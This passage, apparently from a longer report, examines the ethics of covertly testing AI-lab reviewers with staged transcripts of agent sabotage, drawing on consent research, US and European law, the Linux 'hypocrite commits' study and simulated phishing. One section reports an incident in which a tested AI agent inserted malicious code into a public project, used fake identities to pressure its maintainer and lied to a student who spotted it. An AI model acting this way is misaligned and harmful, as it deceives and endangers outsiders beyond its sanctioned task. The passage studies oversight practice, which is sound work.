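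The best evidence on which of these happens comes from a 1998 experiment by Epley and Huff, described by Ortmann and Hertwig. Students took a reading test and received made-up scores, and only some of them learned about the deception afterward. Those who did expected to be more suspicious of information from experimenters in future studies, but they did not rate psychologists in general as less trustworthy. At a lab, the equivalent suspicion would be reviewers doubting what testers and managers tell them. This would matter much more than their opinion of AI safety researchers as a profession, because the lab needs reviewers to believe what they are told. In the online study, too, 31% of the workers who had never been deceived said they would expect to lose trust in researchers if it happened.

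A rise in the number of escalations would not tell the lab which kind of distrust it had caused. It would need to know whose word reviewers check. Suppose some flagged transcripts come with an explanation from the agent, such as that it had permission to delete certain files, and others come with a note from an engineer saying the same thing about the agent's work. In both cases, the reviewer can accept the explanation or open the permission records, and the lab can log which they do. It can use only engineers' notes that are true, so the measurement requires no further deception. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

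| | Reviewer checks an agent's explanation | Reviewer checks an engineer's note |
|---|---|---|
| Before any covert test | 60% | 10% |
| Afterward, if reviewers trust only the agents less | 80% | 10% |
| Afterward, if reviewers trust only their colleagues less | 60% | 30% |

With 100 engineers' notes before the test and 100 after it, a rise from 10% to 30% would be hard to attribute to chance, but a rise from 10% to 15% would be easy to miss. Even this is optimistic, because notes read by the same person are not independent evidence. The lab should also start the covert tests with some reviewers a few months before the others. Otherwise it could not separate the effect of deception from that of a new model or a busy quarter. In a small office, the reviewers who start later will probably hear about the tests early, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

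If reviewers start checking both kinds of explanation more often, it could mean that they distrust everyone, or that they suspect another test and are trying to do well. Some extra checking of engineers is healthy either way, since engineers make mistakes. It would be a worse sign if reviewers still refused to believe a note after the records had confirmed it, took longer to act on true instructions from the incident lead, or stopped bringing their doubts to the safety team.

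The lab could also ask its reviewers how much they trust it, but a general question would probably miss the problem, as the question about psychologists did in Epley and Huff's experiment. It would be more useful to ask whether they would believe the head of safety if he or she told them that no tests were running this month. Subjects often hide their suspicions from experimenters, and employees have more reason to hide theirs from an employer, so someone outside the company should collect the answers. With five reviewers, even an outsider could not promise much anonymity. The lab would also need to ask before its first covert test, because afterward it could not find out how much the reviewers had trusted it before.

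## Consent and ethics review when the people deceived are at work

A lab that wants to keep its reviewers' trust could ask their permission before misleading them. At a university, an ethics review board might require this. A private AI lab usually has no such board, and its reviewers may agree only because they are afraid to refuse their employer.

### Agreeing in advance to be misled

In 2004, the bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed authorized deception, in which researchers get people's consent to being misled. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, which they wrote with Leora Swartzman a year later, includes a model paragraph for consent forms. The paragraph states that the investigators have "intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study", that valid results depend on this, and that participants will get an explanation at the end. It also states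 that an independent ethics committee has checked that the form describes the main risks and benefits accurately. Participants need that assurance because they can't judge the risks themselves without knowing what the deception is.

According to the paper, the warning should be blunt. It criticizes an amphetamine study whose consent form warned only that some information "may be inaccurate", even though the researchers planned to lie to some participants about what they were taking.

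*Honesty in Human Subject Research* suggests warning people about the one topic on which they may be deceived, such as how well a pill works, and promising honesty about everything else. This would suit a lab well, because reviewers who are told they will be misled only about the transcripts in their queue have less reason to doubt a manager who is explaining a new procedure.

Even so, someone who agrees to an unspecified deception may later object to the one actually used. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* points out that different people worry about different aspects of a study, and that researchers may have no good way to learn what worries a particular person without revealing the details. A reviewer might accept staged transcripts in general but resent one that appears to show an agent wrecking a close friend's project.

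### Does the warning spoil the results?

People who know that a lie is coming may try to work out what it is. Martin and Katz (2010), in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tested whether this matters. They told 40 adults, mostly students, that the study was testing a new anesthetic cream, which was really a moisturizer. During the early trials they secretly turned down a painful heat stimulus wherever they had applied the cream, so that it seemed to work. They then applied equal heat to areas treated with the fake anesthetic and areas treated with a control cream. Half the participants had read the model paragraph on authorized deception beforehand.

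The fake anesthetic reduced pain by 1.05 points on a scale from 0 to 10 among people who had read the warning, and by 1.40 among those who had not. The difference was not significant, but with only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed it if the warning had halved the effect. Nine of the warned participants and seven of the others had wondered whether the drug was real. Most of the warned participants said the warning had made them curious, though 30% also reported some anxiety. Nobody declined to take part or withdrew their data.

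Gogtay, Kuyare and colleagues (2020), in *A randomized, controlled, equivalence study of authorized versus non-authorized deception*, enrolled 222 patients having a wisdom tooth removed at a hospital in Mumbai. All got the same painkiller, but the researchers labeled it "expensive" for some and "inexpensive" for others. About half the patients had first signed a form saying they would be deceived in some way. Patients reported similar pain scores with and without this warning.

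In a secondary result, 12.5% of the warned patients given the "expensive" painkiller needed a backup drug, compared with 30.4% of those given the "inexpensive" one. Among the patients who weren't warned, the figures were 34.5% and 30%. The label seemed to influence only the patients who knew the study involved deception, which is not what critics of authorized deception would predict. This may well be chance, but Gogtay and colleagues concluded that authorized deception "may not be truly sterile".

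The two studies differ on whether people want to be warned. In Mumbai, 63% of the patients who had received no warning said they should have had one. In Martin and Katz's experiment, only three of the 20 unwarned participants said so, although 13 of the 20 who had been warned clearly preferred being warned. Martin and Katz suggest that people who have just learned of a deception may play down their feelings to save face, especially when the person asking is the one who deceived them. Employees have even more reason to play down their feelings when talking to a manager.

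Both studies measured pain, not how carefully people read. Participants also received only one warning, shortly before a single deception, whereas a reviewer's agreement might last for years. The mammogram experiment is closer to a reviewer's work. Its radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers even though they had agreed to take part, so advance agreement evidently doesn't keep people on high alert for nine months. But the experiment had no unwarned group, so it cannot show whether the agreement made any difference.

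### Wording for a reviewer's contract

A lab could adapt the model paragraph to a reviewer's job as follows:

> **Notice.** Some of the transcripts you review will be staged. We will not tell you in advance which ones or when. **Permission.** We also ask your permission to mislead you at times about where a transcript came from or why it is in your queue. We will not lie to you about anything else, including your pay, your performance or your safety. A committee that includes people from outside the company has reviewed these tests and their risks. Within one working day of your decision on a staged transcript, we will tell you that it was staged and explain any false statement we made about it. Your results will not affect your pay, promotion or contract, and your managers will not see them under your name. You may refuse this permission, or withdraw it later, without giving a reason. An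 independent adviser will keep your answer confidential.

The notice belongs in the employment contract. It describes a condition of the job, like a call center's notice that supervisors listen to calls, and it is enough for an announced program of seeded items. The permission covers lies, so reviewers need a real chance to say no. If the permission were also in the contract, they could refuse it only by turning down the job. It is better to ask for it on a separate form after the person has started work. The lab should leave out the sentence about the committee if it doesn't have one.

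A refusal is hard to keep confidential in a small team. If one of five reviewers refuses, a manager can't give the whole team a cover story without deceiving that person. If the lab drops the cover story, the manager will realize that someone objected and may guess who. Seeded items covered only by the notice avoid this problem because they don't require a manager to say anything false.

### Why an employee's yes counts for less

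In *Employees as Research Participants*, Resnik treats employees in their own employer's research as vulnerable subjects because they are open to coercion and undue influence at work. Resnik proposes guaranteeing that joining, refusing or withdrawing has no effect on hiring, promotion, performance reviews or benefits. Resnik prefers this to a ban, which would limit employees' freedom and might harm their welfare.

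The pressure can exist without any threat. Kean University's *Research in the Workplace* notes that employees tend to see their employer as an authority they must defer to, and that the mere perception of having no choice is a problem. A reviewer at an AI lab may also believe strongly in the company's safety work and not want to seem to obstruct it. In medicine, *Ethical Considerations for Enrolling “Invested Parties” in Large-Scale Clinical Studies* suggests that staff are more likely to join their own institution's studies out of enthusiasm than coercion. For junior staff, it proposes an independent support person to check that their decision is voluntary.

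Universities and hospitals have tried other protections. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's policy *Research Involving Employees as Subjects* forbids making research participation part of anyone's job and strongly discourages investigators from recruiting their own staff. In the workplace trial described in *A Brief Workplace Training Program to Support Help-Seeking for Mental Ill-Health*, employers could not find out which employees had taken part or see their data.

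An AI lab can't follow all of this. It wants to measure only its own reviewers' performance, so it has to recruit its own staff, and it may reasonably make ordinary testing part of the job. But it can keep the results from the people who decide on pay and promotion. An outside evaluator could hold the consent forms and the reviewers' names, and give the lab only the team's catch rate.

Reviewers who work as contractors are in a weaker position than permanent staff in some ways. A permanent employee who refuses may worry about a promotion or unvested shares. A contractor may worry about losing the contract at renewal. The lab can usually decline to renew without giving a reason, so a promise that refusal will have no consequences is hard to check. A contractor who works through an agency may never have signed anything with the lab, so the notice must appear in the contractor's own agreement,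 and the lab should keep test results from the agency. If the lab pays by the transcript, it must also pay for the staged ones. Otherwise it would be getting unpaid work from people who don't know they are in a test, the practice that students in the survey by Charness and colleagues considered most deceptive.

Since consent at work is never entirely free, it can't be the only safeguard. Ilgen and Bell (2001) similarly argue that psychological research journals should not use informed consent as their only check on whether a study treated people ethically. A disinterested committee can assess whether a test is worth doing and whether it could hurt anyone, which the staff being deceived can't do properly because they must not know the details.

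### When research rules apply to an AI lab

In the United States, the main regulation on research with people is the Common Rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*. It applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It doesn't normally cover a private lab that tests its own reviewers with its own money, however deceptive the test is. It could apply if a federal agency paid for the test, and a university partner might have to follow its own rules even without federal money. Some states go further. Maryland, for example, extends the federal requirements to research on people there regardless of who funds it.

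The Common Rule also covers only research, which it defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A lab that plants transcripts to find out how well its own team catches sabotage by AI agents can therefore call the exercise quality control. If the lab wants to learn how well people in general catch it, the exercise is research. Publishing the results doesn't by itself make the exercise research, since a lab could report its own catch rate, as GovAI recommends, without drawing conclusions about people elsewhere.

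Calling a test "security" often has the same effect, because companies usually test their security to fix their own weaknesses. Banks keep some of these tests secret from nearly all their staff. The Common Rule has an exclusion for national security operations, but it covers only activities that a federal agency has authorized, so a company's security team can't claim it on its own authority. These labels may be legally correct, but they make no difference to the reviewer, whose manager tells the same lie about the extra cases whether the lab files the results under research or quality control.

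If a lab ran its test as federally funded research, it might hope to use the exemption in section 46.104(d)(3) for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree beforehand. The intervention must be brief, harmless and painless, and researchers must have no reason to expect people to find it offensive or embarrassing. The exemption covers deception about the study's nature or purposes only if the deception is authorized, meaning that people agreed in advance to take part, knowing that they would be unaware of these or misled about them. *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), by the federal advisory committee SACHRP, explains that ethics review would add little protection because the risk is low and people's advance agreement respects their autonomy.

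A program of seeded items might not qualify. A year of tests is not brief, even if reading each transcript is, and reviewers who miss a case may well be embarrassed. If the results identified individual reviewers and could damage their careers, an IRB would at least have to check the privacy arrangements.

Without the exemption, the lab would need an IRB's approval, and section 46.116 would normally require informed consent. The IRB can waive or alter that requirement if the risk is minimal, the research could not practicably be done otherwise, and the waiver would not harm people's rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also give participants the relevant information afterward. According to COGR's *Summary of Changes to the Common Rule*, research that uses identifiable information must also be impracticable without it. A lab that needed only a team-wide catch rate would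 struggle to justify keeping names.

An IRB could approve a completely secret test, because authorized deception is required for the exemption but not for all deceptive research. The lab would have to explain, though, why it could not announce the program. BYU's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, one university's guidance, makes the lead investigator responsible for justifying the deception, showing that the alternatives are inadequate, and monitoring and responding to any distress.

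A lab could set up its own committee along the same lines. The Common Rule requires an IRB to have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. It also bars members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest, which would exclude the tester, and probably the head of safety if he or she had commissioned the test.

### Covert monitoring under European law

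European employment law protects employees' privacy, so it can apply even if a lab calls its test quality control. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence, including at work. The Convention binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Employees who lose in their national courts can argue before the European Court of Human Rights that their country failed to protect them.

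*Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) concerned a sales engineer whose employer had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account for customers' inquiries. The company banned personal use of its computers. It recorded his messages for about a week, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him. By 11 votes to 6, the court's Grand Chamber held that Romania had violated Article 8. The national courts had not established whether the company had told him in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring, including that it might read what he wrote. The judgment lists what courts should consider:

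- whether the employer gave clear notice in advance;
- how far the monitoring intruded, and whether it captured the content of messages;
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what consequences the employee suffered;
- what safeguards were in place.

In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the court accepted an employer's covert filming of its staff. A Spanish supermarket was losing thousands of euros of stock a month. The manager put up visible cameras that staff knew about and, without telling them, hidden ones aimed at the checkouts. After ten days of recording, the supermarket dismissed 14 employees for theft. The Grand Chamber found no violation, by 14 votes to 3. It gave weight to the reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, the size of the losses, the short duration of the filming and the fact that the checkouts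 were open to the public. It also warned that a slight suspicion of theft would not justify covert filming.

Both cases were about monitoring employees' real conduct, so they apply to staged transcripts only by analogy. Logging whether a reviewer escalates a transcript is far less intrusive than reading someone's private messages. But a lab measuring its catch rate doesn't suspect anyone of misconduct, so it can't rely on the main justification in *López Ribalda*. Its legal position would be much stronger if it told staff in advance that it stages transcripts and records what they do with them. If the test also captured reviewers' private chats about a suspicious case, the facts would be much closer to those in *Bărbulescu*.

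A lab can rely on consent less under European data protection law than in US research. European data protection authorities think employees can seldom consent freely to an employer's use of their data, so the lab would normally need another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. In Germany, if the staff have elected a works council, the employer generally needs its agreement before introducing technical systems that monitor performance. Most US states give employers much more freedom, although New York requires them to notify new staff in writing if they monitor email or internet use.

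### The "hypocrite commits" study

The aftermath of the University of Minnesota's experiment on Linux showed how angrily reviewers can react to being tested. The experiment is also a warning about ethics boards. In August 2020, the researchers Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu submitted deliberately flawed changes under false identities, without first asking the project's leaders or the maintainers who review changes. The university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering* (2021) says that they submitted four such changes, one of which turned out to be valid, and that none got past review.

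The researchers did not go to the university's IRB until after the experiment, and later explained that they had not considered it research on people. The IRB apparently agreed, as *How to get your University banned in 1 easy step* (2021) noted at the time. Wu and Lu reasoned that they were studying the process for reviewing changes, not the individual reviewers. The Common Rule defines a human subject as someone *about whom* an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, so the argument is not absurd, but it is weak because the experiment measured whether particular maintainers would fall for a trick. An AI lab could use the same argument to avoid reviewing any covert test, by claiming to evaluate its "oversight pipeline" and not the people in it.

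Linux developers called the experiment unethical, according to *Automatic Detecting Unethical Behavior in Open-source Software Projects* (2023). In April 2021, eight months after the deception, another Minnesota project submitted five changes that the university describes as poor in quality but made in good faith. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who already knew about the earlier experiment, mistook them for more deceptive submissions. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) recounts that Linux then banned contributions from Minnesota addresses, including those from people who had nothing to do with the experiment.

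On April 22, the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board said the recent changes appeared to be in good faith. According to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, the foundation and the board also sent the researchers a letter asking them to disclose every flawed change they had submitted and to withdraw their paper. The researchers apologized publicly and withdrew the paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted. In its May statement, the university called the project "ill-conceived" and apologized again.

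One reader defended the study in a comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), arguing that outsiders' complaints about academic ethics were a distraction, since a private individual or an undercover agent could just as easily have sent the flawed changes. The researchers argued that maintainers who knew about the experiment would have behaved differently, and that Linux is important enough to justify finding out how they normally behave. Both points have some force, since attackers don't ask permission and an open test might well have overstated how careful reviewers are.

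But the researchers could have asked one or two of the project's leaders for permission without alerting the maintainers who would review the changes. A leader could then have vouched for the experiment afterward and stopped any flawed change that got through. The researchers also could not have learned much from the experiment, because even if maintainers had recognized all three flawed changes, their true miss rate could have been as high as 63%, by the formula given earlier for a perfect score.

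Linux has since published guidelines for researchers. According to *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024), a study that sent fixes to Linux developers, developers consent under these guidelines to interactions with researchers who contribute in good faith. The researchers' faculty ethics committee gave the study a waiver on the understanding that it would not deceive anyone.

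### When a tested agent deceives outsiders

In July 2026, software developers were again deceived during a test, this time without anyone planning it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge, and had given them internet access and turned off some of their safety filters to measure their full abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

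Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malicious code and posted a warning. Reuters reports that the agent denied this from one account and backed up the denial from another. Demir said the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", but after checking with Anthropic's Claude chatbot he stood by the warning. The maintainer rejected the change. Demir told Reuters he had thought his opponent was a human hacker "because it was clearly lying to me", and he was shocked when AISI told him it was an AI agent. The experience made him more sympathetic to calls for AI labs to be cautious.

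AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of July 28, three days after the behavior began, and shut down the tests within an hour of the alert. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing its account on August 4. It also worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had dealt with, and it contacted others who were affected. Reuters does not give the date on which Demir found out. According to a reader's summary of AISI's technical report, posted under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the institute also promptly brought in the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the companies that had developed the models, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) notes that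 the public account did not name Demir or the project. AISI also said it planned an independent review by METR.

AISI did not deceive Demir by the traditional definition, because it did not intend anyone to believe something false. It says it never instructed the agent to deceive. Its fault is closer to negligence. AISI admits that it had not reconsidered the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved, had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It found no evidence of real-world harm. But Demir spent part of a week arguing with a machine and doubting his own judgment, which psychologists would count as a burden on the subject of an experiment.

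Someone who plans a deception can choose whom to deceive, ask their permission, set limits and prepare a debriefing. The Minnesota researchers did little of this, though they could have done it all. AISI could not have asked Demir's permission because it did not know its agent would contact him, but it told people quickly once it found out. The Minnesota case was therefore the worse breach of trust, even though AISI's agent posed the greater danger to the public.

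An ethics board that reviews only research on human subjects would probably not have looked at AISI's test, because the test was meant to study AI models, not people. A lab that wants to catch such cases needs to check, for every agent test and not just tests of its reviewers, whether the agent could contact anyone who has not agreed to take part. When a lab stages sabotage for its reviewers, using a prewritten transcript avoids the risk that a live agent with internet access will deceive people the tester never intended to involve.

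## What simulated phishing shows about deceiving employees

Many employers already routinely deceive their staff by email. Phishing is fraud by message, in which the sender poses as someone trustworthy to get a password or money, or to install malicious software. In simulated phishing, employers send their own staff harmless imitations and count how many people fall for them. KnowBe4, which sells these tests, was sending more than 10 million a month in 2020, according to a post on its blog, *Tribune Publishing apologizes for fake bonus offer in phishing-simulation email* (Sjouwerman, 2020). Studies of tens of thousands of employees have found that the tests are much better at measuring people's vulnerability to phishing than at reducing it.

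### How a campaign works

A campaign starts with the lure, the story meant to make people click. The security team writes a lure or picks one from a vendor's library, then sets the company's email filter to let it through. The campaign software records who clicks the link, and sometimes who enters a password or reports the email. People who click usually land on a page explaining that the email was a test and how to spot the next one. The industry calls this embedded training. Some employers also send them on a course. Others hide the test even from people who fell for it, for instance by sending them to a genuine website, as Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm describe in *Analysing Simulated Phishing Campaigns for Staff* (2020).

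Click counts can be wrong for ordinary reasons. In one large campaign at a hospital system, a misconfigured filter quarantined nearly all the test emails for one group of staff in each of two months. In other months, Microsoft's security software followed some of the links, and the researchers had to remove those clicks from the data. Volkamer and colleagues add that someone may not click because they were on vacation or a colleague warned them, rather than because they recognized the email as phishing. This is less of a problem for an AI lab because its reviewers record a decision on each transcript, but the tester should still check that the reviewer opened the staged one.

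### What the large studies measured

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a study at a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. They clicked on 5.7% of the emails, and 32% of the employees clicked at least once. A quarter submitted a password or enabled code in an attachment at least once.

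*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed eight monthly campaigns at UC San Diego Health in 2023, covering 19,789 employees and ten lures. The hospital system randomly assigned a fifth of the staff to a control group, who saw only an error page if they clicked. The other four groups got different kinds of embedded training. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month. By the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails.

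The choice of lure made far more difference than the training did, as these four examples show:

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, range across the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

A company that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June could report that clicks had fallen from 31% to under 2%, even if nobody had learned anything. It is also hard to tell in advance which lures will work. Two of the hospital's emails were about changes to staff benefits, and one fooled 8% of recipients while the other fooled 31%.

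A lab that stages sabotage will face the same problem. If reviewers catch 60% of the staged transcripts in spring and 85% in autumn, the autumn ones may have been more obvious. The lab could first measure how hard the transcripts are to catch by trying them on people outside the review team, and then vary the order in which reviewers get them, as the hospital did with its emails. Even then, a catch rate is hard to interpret unless the lab also describes what it staged.

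Employees in both studies knew that their employer ran phishing tests but not when the next one would come, and many were still fooled. Neither study had a comparison group that was unaware of the testing, so the studies can't show how much knowing about it lowered the click rate. But they are evidence against the concern that staff who know about a program will always be on guard and make its results useless.

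### Whether the tests improved anyone's behavior

Lain and colleagues gave only half their participants a training page after a dangerous click. That half clicked 3,593 times in total, compared with 3,087 for the untrained half, and took 27% more dangerous actions. In a follow-up questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This reassurance may have made them less careful, but only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire. The possibility should worry a lab, since a reviewer who learns that a frightening transcript was staged might similarly conclude that the lab has everything under control.

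At the hospital, training helped only slightly. Averaged over all lures, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Ho and colleagues found that people barely looked at the material. More than half the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people finished only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise were later about 19% less likely to click than those who started but didn't finish one, but people who finish such exercises may be more careful anyway.

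*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, 2025) reports a much better result. In a year-long study of more than 1,300 employees at 20 organizations, continuous simulations and training halved the rate of successful attacks within six months. The hospital's results suggest caution about any such fall, because it could be due to easier lures unless an untrained group received the same emails and did worse. I'd give more weight to the two randomized studies, which point to an effect between slightly harmful and slightly helpful.

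This is consistent with the experiments in which planting extra targets made people better at finding rare ones. In the letter-search experiment, one trial in six was an extra target. The hospital sent only one fake email a month, which is far too few to change how often people expect to see phishing. A lab that stages a transcript every few weeks shouldn't expect its reviewers to improve either, so it shouldn't count training as a benefit when deciding whether the deception is worthwhile.

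The same covert emails were a very good way to find out which tools worked. Lain and colleagues also added a warning banner to the test emails for two-thirds of their participants. People without a banner clicked 3,964 times, while equally large groups with a short or a detailed warning clicked 1,427 and 1,289 times. The short warning reduced clicks nearly as much as the detailed one, which the company could hardly have learned by asking people. A lab could similarly give some reviewers a staged transcript with an AI-written summary and others the transcript alone, then change its review process based on the results. That seems a better use of a deceptive test than trying to teach the person it deceived.

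### Punishing and retraining people who fail

Employers often make people who fall for a phishing test take further training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* describes an earlier study, by Gordon and others, of employees at an American healthcare organization who had failed at least five tests in two years. The organization required them to take intensive training, but they still failed the next five tests more often than their colleagues. This suggests that a course won't bring repeat clickers down to the average failure rate, though it may still have helped them, because they had started out much worse than everyone else.

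Threatening employees seems to work about as well as training them. In a later study by Lain's group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), embedded training slightly reduced later failures, but employees who got it did no better than those who were only emailed a warning of consequences if they failed again, according to Ho and colleagues. They infer that training mostly works by reminding people that phishing exists. A friendly reminder might therefore work as well as a threat, though an employer could take the finding as an argument for threats.

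Volkamer and colleagues consider it indefensible to punish people for failing a phishing test. Staff can't reliably tell a realistic test from a real attack, so the employer is punishing them for failing at an impossible task. Punishment also makes them less willing to report. Someone who has just typed a password into a criminal's website may be the first to realize that the company is under attack, but will keep quiet if they expect trouble. Others may assume that the email was another test and that the company has already recorded their failure. Lain and colleagues found that only 6% of employees who fell for a test and were not sent to a training page reported it immediately afterward.

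The lab equivalent is a reviewer who dismisses a transcript and has second thoughts that evening. The lab wants that person to reopen the case, but a reviewer who expects retraining or a bad appraisal has a reason not to. Promising that misses on staged transcripts won't count isn't enough, because the reviewer doesn't know whether this one was staged. Volkamer and colleagues likewise argue that an employer that promises no consequences for falling for a simulated phishing email has to promise the same for a real one. A lab might reasonably exclude gross negligence, such as dismissing files unread, but it should treat honest mistakes on real cases as leniently as mistakes on staged ones.

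UC San Diego Health assured its staff that their results would not affect their employment. That is a sensible minimum, particularly since over half of them failed at least once within eight months. Retraining everyone who failed would have meant retraining most of the workforce.

### Fake bonuses and a fake Ebola case

In September 2020, Tribune Publishing, the owner of the *Chicago Tribune* and other newspapers, sent its staff a simulated phishing email promising bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000. The email attributed the bonuses to the company's "ongoing efforts to cut our costs". Staff had recently gone through furloughs, pay cuts and newsroom closures. CBS News' *Tribune workers got an email dangling a bonus* quotes a reporter who wanted the company to fire everyone involved. Tribune apologized for the topic, which it called misleading and insensitive, but said that real attackers often use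 such language and had fooled the company before.

In a letter published by the NewsGuild (2020), nine of the newspapers' unions complained that the company had used a false promise of money to bait people who were short of it. They also asked the company to excuse from training those who had clicked. They didn't ask it to stop testing people or to announce tests in advance. The letter makes it fairly clear that staff objected to the use of a promise of money at that time and to the follow-up training.

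The domain registrar GoDaddy did much the same in December. Its email thanked employees for a record year and offered a $650 holiday bonus if they filled in their details. About 500 people responded. Two days later, as The Copper Courier reported, the security chief told them they had failed a test and would have to retake a training course. The company had laid off or reassigned hundreds of people that year. It later apologized. In a statement carried by NDTV, it acknowledged that some employees had found the test insensitive but pointed out that it mimicked real attacks. The timing made it worse, because the email came just before the holidays and the company left people expecting the money for two days.

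On a Sunday morning in August 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent staff, faculty and student employees a simulated phishing email saying that someone on campus had Ebola. The university's health center had to post a notice that day, *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024), saying there were no cases. The security chief apologized the next day for causing panic and potentially undermining trust in public health messages.

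Alicia Riley, a sociologist there who studies deaths from infectious disease, told the local news site Lookout that she believed the email at first. She then became suspicious, checked with colleagues and reported it, as the testers wanted. The reply began with "Good news" and congratulated her on identifying a simulation. She was furious, and objected to the testers using Ebola at all, sending the email on a Sunday, and blaming South Africa for the case, which she said fed racist misinformation about disease. People who pass a test can evidently resent it as much as those who fail. A lab that tells a reviewer they correctly spotted a staged attack should probably begin by apologizing for the alarm.

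Each email resembled something a real attacker might send, but its realism did not justify sending it. According to Hughey's *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity* (2024), the Santa Cruz test was based on a real incident. In 2022, Oregon Health & Science University copied a real scam word for word, offering employees up to $7,500 in pandemic hardship aid. The AP (2022) reported that the university then admitted the real scam had been exploitative and its own version had felt the same.

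These incidents made the news because they were unusually crass, so we can't infer from them how most people feel about ordinary tests. Staff can evidently approve of ordinary tests and still find them stressful. Interview studies suggest that many employees like the tests as a chance to learn, though people who agree to be interviewed may view them more favorably than those who don't. Other research has found stress and a loss of confidence among employees. Ho and colleagues cite one case study, Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues' *Simulated Stress* (2024), as evidence of both.

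A lab can avoid most of this trouble by choosing carefully what it stages and when. A transcript of an agent interfering with an experiment is alarming enough without also revealing that layoffs are coming or that a colleague is under investigation, even if a real agent might well come across such things. The lab should also avoid staging anything just after bad news or late on a Friday.

### Should employers announce the tests?

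Volkamer and colleagues conclude that many organizations may get better protection for less money by combining technical defenses, a good reporting system and other ways of making staff aware of phishing. They argue that an employer running a phishing test is in effect attacking its own staff while they try to work. The tests can also weaken security, because the filter has to let suspicious emails through and real attackers can pose as the organizers of a test. Sasse said in a press release from KIT (2020), the German university where the other two authors work, that starting a campaign without telling staff is unfair and doesn't improve their trust in management. But Volkamer and colleagues concede that announcing a campaign prominently changes the result, because staff scrutinize their email more closely and warn one another.

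Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) proposes dropping the deception. It compares phishing tests to early fire drills, which testers sometimes held without warning. Those drills tended to injure people more than they improved survival, whereas wider doors and sprinklers saved lives. US government rules for cloud providers require Google to run annual phishing tests, and the company complains that these flood its security team with needless reports and make employees feel that the team is tricking them. It would prefer to send an email that begins "Hello! I am a Phishing Email" and asks the recipient to report it. Google could then count how many people reported the email and measure how long they took.

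Google's drill would show whether people know how to report an attack, but not whether they would notice one. That matters less for fires, since a smoke alarm usually detects them. It may matter less for Google too, because it has replaced passwords with login methods that are much harder to steal, and says it hasn't seriously worried about password phishing for nearly a decade. An AI lab has no such substitute for a reviewer's judgment. It should use the drill to test reporting, by giving reviewers a transcript plainly marked as an exercise and timing how long the escalation takes to reach the incident lead, but this wouldn't show whether they would have escalated an unmarked transcript.

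The case for covert tests rests on results like those from the hospital. An announced test could not have shown that an email about vacation policy would fool nearly a third of the staff, or that people who had avoided seven lures would fall for an eighth. In *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* (2018), Resnik and Finn argue that researchers may run such tests without prior consent if they minimize the risks, protect confidentiality, let people opt out before the study begins and debrief them afterward. The large studies did not meet all of these conditions. Lain and colleagues report that the company neither obtained informed consent for the study nor debriefed participants, and the hospital revealed the test only to staff who landed on a training page. Ho's team asked a university review board, which declared that the work was not research on human subjects because the hospital had already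 collected the data and made it anonymous.

An AI lab could meet most of Resnik and Finn's conditions more easily than a company with thousands of employees, since it can debrief five reviewers in person. Letting reviewers opt out is harder, because if the two least confident ones drop out, the lab is no longer measuring its whole review team.

### Where the comparison breaks down

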